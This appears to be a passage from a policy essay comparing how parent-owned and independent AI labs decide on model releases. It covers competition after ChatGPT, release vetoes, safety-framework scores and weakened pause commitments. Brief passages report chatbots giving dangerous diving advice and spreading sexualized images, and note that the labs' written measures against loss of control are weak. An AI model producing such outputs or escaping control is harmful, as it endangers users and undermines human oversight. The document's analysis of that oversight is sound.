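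Microsoft hurried for a different reason. Bing was far behind Google in search, so a chatbot that replaced ordinary searches would cost Microsoft little revenue and might win it many new users. In the inequality, Microsoft had a large G, while Google had a large qB. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues in March 2023 that whoever releases a new kind of product first wins in the long run because of the head start. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about faults that Microsoft could fix later, but he did not explain which harms a company could fix later. If he was right about the advantage of being first, even a parent whose existing business is not threatened has a reason to cut reviews short.

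Large companies can also reach people unusually quickly. Google could put a model in front of billions of users through search and phones, and Microsoft could do so through Windows and Office. This reach makes a release more profitable, but it also exposes more people to a fault before anyone corrects it. Rivals can also try to take some of that reach away. In early 2023 Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the search engine on its devices, and Google could have lost many searches at once.

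Investors added to the pressure. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after a factual error, but Coulter and Bensinger report that investors were also disappointed by Google's presentation, which gave no date for putting Bard into search, and worried that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Microsoft's shares rose by about 3% that day. An executive could have concluded that Google needed to check its answers better, or that it needed to move faster.

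Pichai told the New York Times that Google would be "bold and ship things" while being very responsible. In April, Fortune (2023) complained that the public learned almost nothing new from his promise to add AI to search. When Google and Microsoft reported their results in October, Meyer (2023) judged in *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race* that Microsoft's gamble was working out well. The Sydney episode had already happened by then, but it had not stopped observers from rewarding Microsoft's speed.

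Bard, Gemini's images and AI Overviews all brought Google the ridicule that executives had expected from LaMDA. But by October 2025 Gemini had 650 million monthly users, and in November Google put Gemini 3 into search faster than any previous model. Google may have gained fewer users because of the scandals, but they did not ruin it. A parent that survives several embarrassments has reason to lower its estimate of R, so the fear that held back LaMDA may not return even if competition eases.

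### How much caution Google kept

Google changed course less completely than its critics can make it sound. It opened Bard to the public 111 days after ChatGPT appeared, but only to some users and outside its search engine. Some employees thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Analyst Ben Bajarin told Fast Company Middle East that he saw Google's hesitation as a sign of a mature company rather than a sluggish one. A year after ChatGPT's release, Axios still found Google ambivalent about AI, partly because of possible harms and partly because AI summaries might undermine its advertising.

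Releasing second does not prove that Google was cautious, however, because it needed time to turn LaMDA into a product and tried to announce Bard before Microsoft's event. Bard's gradual release is better evidence, since Google could have given it to everyone at once. That choice is consistent with concern for users as well as for Google's brand.

Google did not release Bard in the European Union until July 2023, although ChatGPT was already available there. In June, Ireland's data protection regulator said Google had not given it enough information about privacy. The delay therefore had more to do with European law than with Google's own reviewers. Still, a large company with a long history of disputes with European regulators may take such objections more seriously than a start-up would. OpenAI released ChatGPT in Europe and then faced a temporary ban in Italy.

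Some of the restraint Google gave up may not have been worth keeping. A former employee said that before the code red, Google's engineers had trouble even getting access to the company's most advanced models. Gaurav Nemade, who had wanted to release Meena, saw "some positive changes" in the new urgency. A parent can be too cautious, so a faster review of a harmless writing tool could be an improvement. It is harder to defend releasing a chatbot that gave dangerous diving advice after reviewers had asked to block it, even if few people would have followed the advice.

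### Whether independent labs react in the same way

OpenAI, an independent lab, started the rush by releasing ChatGPT while Google was still holding LaMDA back. Smaller companies such as Perplexity and You.com were already offering search engines with chatbots. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, said in January 2023 that she had expected China to push American companies to move faster, "but looks like it's start-ups". A cautious parent may therefore restrain its own lab for years and then give way because a lab it doesn't own has released a product.

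Three years later OpenAI had a leading product to defend, though it had no corporate parent. ChatGPT, its core business, then had about 800 million weekly users. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and on 1 December Altman declared his own "code red", telling employees that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". He moved more resources into improving ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including plans for advertising. He also said that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week.

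Goldman's account of the memo mentions no cut to safety testing, so it would be wrong to equate the two code reds. Google's came with a plan to shorten reviews and accept more risk. OpenAI's is evidence that an independent lab feels the same pressure, but not that it lowered its standards in response. When Altman mocked Google's use of "recalibrate" in 2023, he promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

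Some evidence suggests that an earlier OpenAI launch strained its testing. In spring 2024, an OpenAI representative realised that there would be little time to test GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, before its launch date. He agreed with company leaders that if the new model gave alarming results, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution because it let OpenAI keep its date without ignoring a bad result. Staff also rehearsed the tests for weeks so that they could start as soon as the model was ready, the representative told The Washington Post, whose article the Sun Journal reprinted. But the tests still had to fit the schedule, much as they did at Google, and OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual conference.

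Corporate-owned and independent labs differ more in when they feel pressure. Google felt little until ChatGPT threatened search, and then its standards changed within weeks. An independent lab needs revenue or new investment to keep going, even when no rival has surprised it. When Altman declared his code red, OpenAI was spending more than it earned and counting on raising another $100 billion. Alphabet could pay for a delay out of its advertising profits, as long as it believed the delay would not put those profits at risk.

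## Control: who in a parent-owned lab can delay or stop a release

For years after buying DeepMind in 2014, Google let the lab lose money without requiring it to sell anything to the public. DeepMind's published accounts show a loss of £477 million for 2019, and Alphabet wrote off about £1.1 billion of the lab's debts that year. Alphabet's 2019 revenue was $162 billion, enough to cover the loss in less than a day and a half. DeepMind reported a small profit in 2020, but all its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so the profit depended on what they chose to pay.

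Google's money let DeepMind operate without a product, so the lab had nothing to release too early. In that sense the money made DeepMind cautious, whether or not anyone there was careful. But Google could also decide how long to keep paying and what it wanted in return.

### Money that the parent can withdraw

*DeepMind and Google* reports that DeepMind's founders raised £2 million from early investors and that Google later bought the company for $600 million. Sifted puts the price at $400 million. Sifted also reports that after the sale, DeepMind had Google's money and hardware and was free to do research with no immediate commercial use, on subjects such as robotics, safety and protein folding.

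An independent lab depends on investors and customers, who usually want products, but it can use money it has already raised to fund a delay if its leaders agree. DeepMind could afford a delay only while Google was willing to fund it.

Google became less patient after ChatGPT. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and Sundar Pichai said the combined group would "significantly accelerate our progress" (*Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*). Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, took charge of the new group. Around that time he told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn" (*Book review*).

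The merger removed much of DeepMind's separation from Google's products, but it also gave Hassabis authority over them. He had not been in charge of LaMDA, whereas his group built Gemini. He was therefore better placed after 2023 to slow Google down if he wanted to.

In principle, a parent can keep protecting its lab even when the lab falls behind. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, said in August 2026 that having the best models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do very well without them. Google has its own chips, a cloud business and products with billions of users. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports his comments alongside interviews with three current DeepMind engineers and one former employee. Google could have given its lab more time but did not,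 and one of the engineers had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time because of the pressure to catch up.

### What Google promised DeepMind

DeepMind's founders tried to limit Google's control when they sold the company. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms, under which DeepMind would operate as a separate entity. The terms reportedly also included an independent ethics board and a ban on military use of the lab's technology. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder, pressed hardest for the board, according to *Book review*. Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders can't check how firm these promises were.

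Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, says that the board met once, informally, in 2015 and that the company then effectively abandoned it. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* quotes his list of the lab's failed safeguards. Kirsch is a critic of Google's military work, but DeepMind's managers next asked for stronger legal protection, which fits his account.

DeepMind negotiated with Google for years for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the lab's proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that some non-profit groups use. Google called off the talks in April 2021, and DeepMind's work would instead go before an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives. A plausible motive, given in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*,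 is that Google was covering the lab's large losses and badly wanted to earn something from its researchers.

A board of executives can catch mistakes, but it has little power to resist the company's priorities, because the people who decide whether a product is safe also want it released or report to someone who does.

Hassabis has said he gave up on "trustless negotiation" and put his energy into "creating real trust", adding that "Safety isn't about governance structures". Events at OpenAI lend his view some support. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, and used it in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he was back within five days. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but its offer made the board's decision impossible to sustain.

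But trust depends on particular people staying in their jobs and continuing to want the same things. DeepMind had no legal way to hold Google to an understanding between Hassabis and Pichai.

### Publication and weapons

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, partly by imposing a delay of up to six months on generative AI papers it considered strategically important. The reported aim was to keep rivals from using Google's ideas. Such a delay can also be cautious if a paper would help someone misuse a model, but a company that controls publication for commercial reasons can hold back findings about its own models' faults.

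That February, Google had already dropped the commitment in its 2018 AI principles not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change and has since said that "nothing's changed about our principles".

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. This was a release decision because it gave a new customer access to the models and set what that customer could do with them. DeepMind's staff tried to stop it, and this is their best-documented attempt to stop a release.

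Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, tried to stop the deal from inside the company. He organized a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose it, and more than 250 DeepMind employees signed. He also proposed a body to review such contracts, with Dean as a possible head. Turner says Dean did not champion the idea, although Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Turner also wrote to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They did not act on the proposal before Google signed the deal.

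Turner resigned in June. In August, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over the contract. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter to Pichai. Nolan places the letter after the deal, while *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* says Google went ahead with the deal despite the letter.

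These accounts come mostly from people who lost the argument, and nobody has shown that Hassabis privately objected and Pichai overruled him. Hassabis may have agreed with the deal, or thought that opposing it would be a poor use of his influence. Either way, the original ban on military use gave DeepMind no protection that its staff could invoke.

The parent's size probably weakened the staff's leverage further. The 580 people who signed the letter were about a third of 1% of a workforce of more than 180,000, and Google could lose all of them and still have its search business. At OpenAI in 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the chief executive was reinstated, and he was. They were not asking for more caution, but they had leverage because the company could not have continued without them.

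Some of DeepMind's London staff began trying to unionize in May 2026 to regain influence. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service. By August the two sides still disagreed on basic questions, such as which employees the union should cover.

The contract is weak evidence of how parent-owned and independent labs differ, because the two independent labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, made different choices. OpenAI signed a similar deal, as did xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. The split suggests that the views of the people in control mattered more than the lack of a parent.

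### Hassabis on the pace of AI

In July 2026 Hassabis published an essay proposing a standards body within the US government to test the most capable models. Labs would at first share models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. Hassabis wrote that people could solve the technical risks of AI "only if we give ourselves the time and space", and that the field was not doing so.

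The Future of Life Institute reports that Hassabis has also said he would support a pause in development, but that all such statements from lab leaders depend on other companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms everyone can verify. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that advanced AI could destroy humanity, was disappointed that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a test showed a model was dangerous.

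Hassabis was asking governments and competitors to make a slowdown possible, not announcing that Google would delay anything by itself. This is reasonable if he thinks one company's delay would only let its rivals get ahead, but it leaves open whether he could have delayed a release if he had wanted to.

On 5 August Hassabis stopped running the lab and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily work. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message to employees from Pichai and Hassabis, announced these changes. Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president of Google DeepMind who reports to Pichai, and Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the lab. Pichai told the staff that they had to "continue to move fast and with clear purpose".

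Nolan (2026) reports in *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* that several engineers feared the "firewall" between the lab and its parent was breaking down. Google replied that the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. The change may have been smaller than it looked, since Peers writes in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. If so, the lab had lost some of its separation before anyone's title changed, and the engineers were partly reacting to news of something that had already happened.

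Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates around this time. Three engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding abilities, so the delays don't show that anyone at DeepMind was using a right to stop a release for safety reasons.

### xAI after SpaceX bought it

SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports a price of $526.59 per xAI share. Musk said the purpose was to run AI computers on solar-powered satellites, but xAI also needed money. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that the lab had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, and that regulators were increasingly scrutinizing it because its chatbot had spread sexualized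 images.

SpaceX could protect its lab from financial pressure less than Google once protected DeepMind. It reported a net loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion when it published its filing for a stock market listing in May (Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026)). A parent that loses money has to raise more from investors, as an independent lab does, so it can't easily fund its lab through a delayed release.

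Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led xAI's research and safety work, announced his departure eight days after the purchase. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that six of the twelve founders had gone by then. Musk said xAI had parted with some people in a reorganization to "improve speed of execution". But one former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Another told The Verge that xAI had let its safety team go and kept little or no safety review (*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*).

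The dates make it hard to blame SpaceX for this. Five of the six founders had left within the previous year, most of which preceded the deal. The safety team's dismissal may also have preceded the deal, since the employee who described it linked it to Grok's earlier turn towards sexual content. Devin Kim, a former engineer, claims in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about Grok's safety, shortly before he was to present them to the company's leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). No court has ruled on his claim.

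But SpaceX doesn't seem to have repaired the damage quickly either. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June, found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The lab had published a fuller safety framework, but it had no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. SpaceX was about to seek a record sum from public investors, so it had good reason to avoid another Grok scandal. Four months is a short time to rebuild a team, though, and the evidence doesn't cover what happened later in the year.

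Musk ran both companies before the deal, so the case is also a poor guide to other parents. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its prospectus, he can elect the whole board as long as he holds a majority of the votes, and the company planned to use Nasdaq's exemptions for companies with a controlling shareholder.

### Who decides under the written frameworks

Who decides on a release matters most when people inside the company disagree about the danger. Under the release inequality, the parent with no rival may wait if it uses its safety team's estimate of the danger but release if it uses its product team's.

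Once a rival threatens the core business, the parent may approve a release under either estimate. A safety officer who weighs the company's costs and benefits as the chief executive does would approve it too. To stop the release, the officer would need both a veto and a risk limit that doesn't rise with competition.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, describes its governance in one short paragraph. Google says it has clearly allocated responsibility for assessing and reducing risks, and has legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalating problems. Google doesn't name anyone who makes the final decision. Elsewhere, the framework refers to an "appropriate governance function", which can allow a small group of trusted testers to use a model without a full assessment. Version 2.0, from February 2025, gave examples of the bodies that would approve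 Google's response to a dangerous model, including the lab's own AGI Safety Council.

A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, reviewed the update in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer thought it was better than the previous version but called the governance section thin because it left out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also noticed that the text now uses "Google" where earlier versions used "Google DeepMind". This could be a drafting choice, but it fits the lab's closer integration with its parent.

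The Future of Life Institute also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. It recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and commission an independent audit. Google may have such a body but not have described it publicly. In that case, outsiders could not tell whether Google had followed its own rules, and an internal reviewer under pressure to approve a release could not point to a public promise.

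Meta's framework of February 2025 is a little more explicit. A leadership team considers the risk assessment and can approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards, but Meta doesn't say who sits on the team. The institute has since credited Meta with explaining in more detail how it identifies risks, but still recommends that Meta set up a way to audit the framework.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, reviews test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and the institute's first recommendation to OpenAI was to remove that power. Under commitments the company made to Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can also require further safeguards or halt a release. On paper, this is the strongest power to stop a release at any of these developers. The safety committee's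 chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the for-profit company's board.

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out its safety framework. Under the version in force for most of 2025, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and normally shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can't block a release directly and would have to use its power over board seats to choose directors willing to overrule the chief executive, which is slow. Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in 2024, is one of Anthropic's founders, so he has more standing than an ordinary employee but is less independent of the company's commercial success.

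| Developer | Who decides on a release | Who else can affect the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google does not name anyone | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers, who can escalate a problem |
| Meta | A leadership team with unnamed members | Research and product teams, and other reviewers as needed |
| xAI | Unclear | Musk, who controls the parent's board elections |
| OpenAI | The company's leaders | An advisory group that they can overrule, and a board committee that can halt a release |
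| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 rules) | The board, and the trust through its choice of directors |

The two independent labs are more open about who decides on a release than the three parent-owned ones. Ownership could explain this. A large company sells the same model through many products, so a release may need the agreement of several divisions, and its lawyers may advise against publishing promises that a court could later hold against it. The founders' beliefs are at least as good an explanation, since both OpenAI and Anthropic adopted unusual structures to limit commercial pressure. Five developers are too few to separate the two explanations.

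### Lawyers, security staff and audit committees

A large parent has people who can slow a release even if its safety framework doesn't mention them. Its lawyers worry about lawsuits and regulators, its security engineers look for ways to attack its products, and its directors have duties to outside shareholders. A start-up may have only a small legal team and directors who all know the founders.

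This argument is most convincing for security. Google tests its infrastructure by having people try to break into it, and version 3.1 raised the recommended standard for protecting models that could be dangerous if misused. According to the GovAI reviewer, the new standard includes teams that look for insider threats, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock incident response. A parent that already protects billions of users' data can extend this work to a lab much more cheaply than a start-up can build it. But these measures mainly stop people from stealing or altering a model, and the company could still release a well-guarded model that it shouldn't.

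Lawyers can delay a release, as Google's dispute with the Irish privacy regulator over Bard showed. But their first duty is to the company, whose priorities can change. In December 2022, Google's top lawyer asked the executives who reviewed the safety of its products to go along with the company's priorities. Someone who reports to the chief executive can advise caution but has no independent power to require it.

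The directors on an audit committee oversee a company's accounts and financial controls. They might ask whether management has told investors about a serious risk, but they don't usually judge whether an AI model is safe. Outside investors tend to ask similar questions. SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's filing left out Musk's remark that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The group wanted to know whether departures from xAI had reduced its value. A missing safety team could matter to that question, but only if it affects the value of the shares.

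Even this check is no longer limited to labs with a parent. Nasdaq requires listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors. Its exemptions for companies with a controlling shareholder don't cover this requirement, so it applies to SpaceX, which Musk controls. It has also applied to Anthropic since November 2026.

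## Written safety commitments of parent-owned and independent labs

Anthropic and OpenAI, both independent labs, have published the most detailed safety frameworks of the leading AI developers. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Magic, which builds coding tools, are also independent, but their frameworks are among the least detailed. Labs with a corporate parent mostly fall in between. Two non-profits, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, have scored the developers in enough detail to quantify this pattern, although neither was studying ownership.

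### How the two assessments work

In SaferAI's study, Stelling and colleagues compared twelve frameworks with the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governing the people who make decisions. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion. A bare mention scored 10%, and a structured approach with important gaps scored 50%. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

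The scores are based only on the written frameworks, so a company that tests its models carefully scores low if it writes little about the testing, and a well-written framework scores high even if the company ignores it. The scores also don't measure whether thresholds are set at the right level. A developer could define a dangerous ability precisely but set the threshold so high that no test would catch the problem before release. The standard is demanding enough that a company that copied the best passage on every criterion from its rivals would still score only 54%.

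The study's scores describe what companies promised in 2025, not what they promise now. For Anthropic, the study used version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Safety frameworks are only one of six areas covered by the summer 2026 edition of the institute's AI Safety Index. The others include test results, recent harms and protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators across the six areas and sent each developer a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. This was the first time xAI didn't answer. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps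 the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

The experts saw more than SaferAI did, but most of it was still material that companies chose to publish. The institute says it can't assess how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. That probably hurts large parents most, since security is their clearest advantage. A company can also earn credit for answering the survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be controlled. A lab could release its models very carefully and still disagree with that statement.

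The two assessments only partly confirm each other, because the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts did the grading. Assessments that look at different things can disagree. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a third assessment that looks at conduct more widely, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Meta's framework is more explicit than Google's about how the company will look for threats, while Google's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

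### SaferAI's scores by ownership

| Developer | Kind of lab | Overall score | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Independent | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | Hard to class | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | Parent-owned | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Parent-owned | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | Parent-owned | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | Parent-owned | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | Hard to class | 16% | 16% |
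| NVIDIA | Parent-owned | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | Independent | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | Parent-owned | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | Independent | 8% | 7% |
| Mean of four independent labs (arithmetic) | | 21.5% | 25.3% |
| Mean of six parent-owned labs (arithmetic) | | 17.2% | 19.0% |

NVIDIA earns its money from chips, and Naver runs a South Korean search engine. The averages exclude G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, partly because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. They also exclude xAI, which published its framework six months before SpaceX bought the company.

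The independent labs lead by 4.3 percentage points, but this lead comes entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without them, the independent mean would be 9.5%. Chance could also easily produce a gap of this size. There are 210 ways to pick four of the ten developers, and in 47 of them (22%) the chosen four lead the other six by at least this much.

The scores also leave out every company without a framework. Mistral and Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) promised one at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not published it, and Alibaba never promised one. If these three scored zero, the mean would be 14.3% for independent labs and 14.7% for parent-owned ones. A zero may be unfair to a company with unpublished rules, but a fairer treatment of the missing companies is unlikely to reveal a large advantage for either group.

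### The index by ownership

| Developer | Kind of lab | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Independent | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Parent-owned | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Parent-owned | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Independent | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Parent-owned | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
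| xAI | Parent-owned since February 2026, with doubts | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Doubtful | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Independent | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 |

The scale runs from 0 to 4.3, and no company has scored above a C+ in these three editions. In summer 2026, independent labs again held both the highest and the lowest place. How the two groups compare on average depends on how one treats the two doubtful cases, DeepSeek and xAI.

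| Treatment of the doubtful cases | Independent mean (arithmetic) | Parent-owned mean (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek independent, xAI parent-owned | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek parent-owned, xAI parent-owned | 1.54 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek left out, xAI parent-owned | 1.54 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek left out, xAI independent | 1.36 | 1.40 |

Counting DeepSeek as parent-owned, because a hedge fund backed it, more than quadruples the independent labs' lead. Moving xAI to the other group puts the parent-owned labs slightly ahead. The difference between the groups is not good evidence that ownership matters, because moving one company can reverse it.

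The scores also change a lot between editions. DeepSeek rose from 0.37 in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 edition to 1.02 that winter, then fell to 0.47. That swing is larger than any gap between the two groups. Some of it may reflect changes at DeepSeek, but the institute has also changed its indicators and its panel.

The trend is clearer among the large American companies. Over the year, Google DeepMind's overall score rose by 0.25 and Meta's by 0.26, while Anthropic's did not change. In the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition, Meta's framework got a D+ and Google DeepMind's a C+. By summer 2026, Meta's grade was a C- and Google DeepMind's a C, so Google DeepMind's overall gain doesn't mean that its written commitments got stronger. Meta had published a second version of its framework in April 2026, which covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and chemical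 and biological weapons. Legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching, so the update may owe more to regulation than to Meta's structure.

Excluding DeepSeek, the summer 2026 grades for safety frameworks average about 1.4 grade points for both parent-owned and independent labs. Anthropic (B-) and OpenAI (C+) received the two highest grades, but Z.ai (D-) and Mistral (F) lower the independent labs' average to about that of the parent-owned labs.

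### Governance and security

On risk governance, Google DeepMind scored 12% and Meta 15%, both below the median of 20%. Microsoft (25%) and Amazon (21%) scored above the median but below Anthropic and OpenAI. One might expect a large company's lab to do well on governance, even if its scientists are unsure how to measure the dangers of AI, because the company already has auditors and risk managers.

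Anthropic gained most from rules that protect people who object. It promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the complaint concerned the officer in charge. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. It committed to outside review, but the reviewers would check only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". They could confirm that Anthropic had written a required report, for example, but would not have to say whether the report's conclusion was right.

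Parent companies had some strengths of their own. Microsoft was the only developer to assign risks explicitly to specific kinds of senior executive. It also scored highest for internal audit, although it wasn't clear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure. NVIDIA promised regular safety drills. Naver's board or its risk committee makes the final decision on serious risks, which earned the company 90% for board oversight, the same as OpenAI. So a parent company can put a clear power to stop a release in writing. Having no parent doesn't guarantee good governance, as Cohere and Magic show.

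Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI may need different practices from ordinary corporate governance, that large companies may not have carried their existing practices into their frameworks, or that developers with less capable models may feel less pressure to explain themselves. The second explanation seems likely for Google, because Nasdaq requires Alphabet, as a listed company, to have an audit committee whether or not Google's AI framework mentions one.

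Having a parent seems to help most with security. Amazon scored 74% for measures to stop people stealing its models, the highest score of any company. It wrote nearly three pages about them and named the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft scored 49%, and Anthropic and OpenAI scored 40% each. But Meta scored only 10% and Naver scored zero. Amazon and Microsoft both sell cloud computing to businesses, which want detailed assurances about security before they hand over their data. The parent's business may therefore matter more than whether a lab has a parent.

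### How much harm the companies would accept

The frameworks differ widely on what counts as a disaster. For OpenAI, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic sets its threshold in a separate compliance document, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is close to the definition in California's law. Google uses terms such as "severe harm" without giving a number. Meta doesn't give one either, but it describes specific outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from scams.

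None of the companies whose commitments include numbers had a large corporate parent when they wrote them. That could be because a parent's lawyers prefer vaguer language, which is harder to use in court. It could equally be a coincidence, since only five companies are involved.

Even with these numbers, the commitments don't settle when a company would refuse to release a model. The numbers partly describe H, the size of the harm in the release inequality, but not p, its probability. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that stated how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. Two labs could both release under the same text even if one put the chance of thousands of deaths at 1% and the other put it at one in a million.

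The safeguards are also vague. A developer could promise, for instance, that attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help would succeed less than 1% of the time, but none of the twelve made a promise like this. Measures against loss of control were even weaker. Their median score was 6%, and most companies described research they hoped to do. Parent-owned and independent labs differ little on these points, possibly because nobody yet knows how to write a better rule.

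### How the pause commitments changed

A firm pause commitment could stop a company from accepting more risk when a rival threatens it, because the commitment is supposed to hold even when keeping it hurts the business. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their promises, and several of the changes let a company adjust its limits based on what competitors do.

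#### Anthropic

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment didn't depend on anyone else pausing.

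By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic's policy had an exception. If another developer built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally. It separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do by itself, and includes an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The Future of Life Institute found Anthropic's own commitments less ambitious than the company's recommendations to the industry. One reviewer described the new position as a "consideration" of pausing that depends on competitors.

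Anthropic's main reason, as GovAI explains, was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If only Anthropic slowed down, it would fall behind while others went on building dangerous models. This is a serious argument, since a careful lab that stops competing may have less influence over how the technology develops. But the same was true in 2023, when Anthropic made its promise. Probably the promise had since become harder to keep, or Anthropic had become less confident that its rivals would make and keep similar ones.

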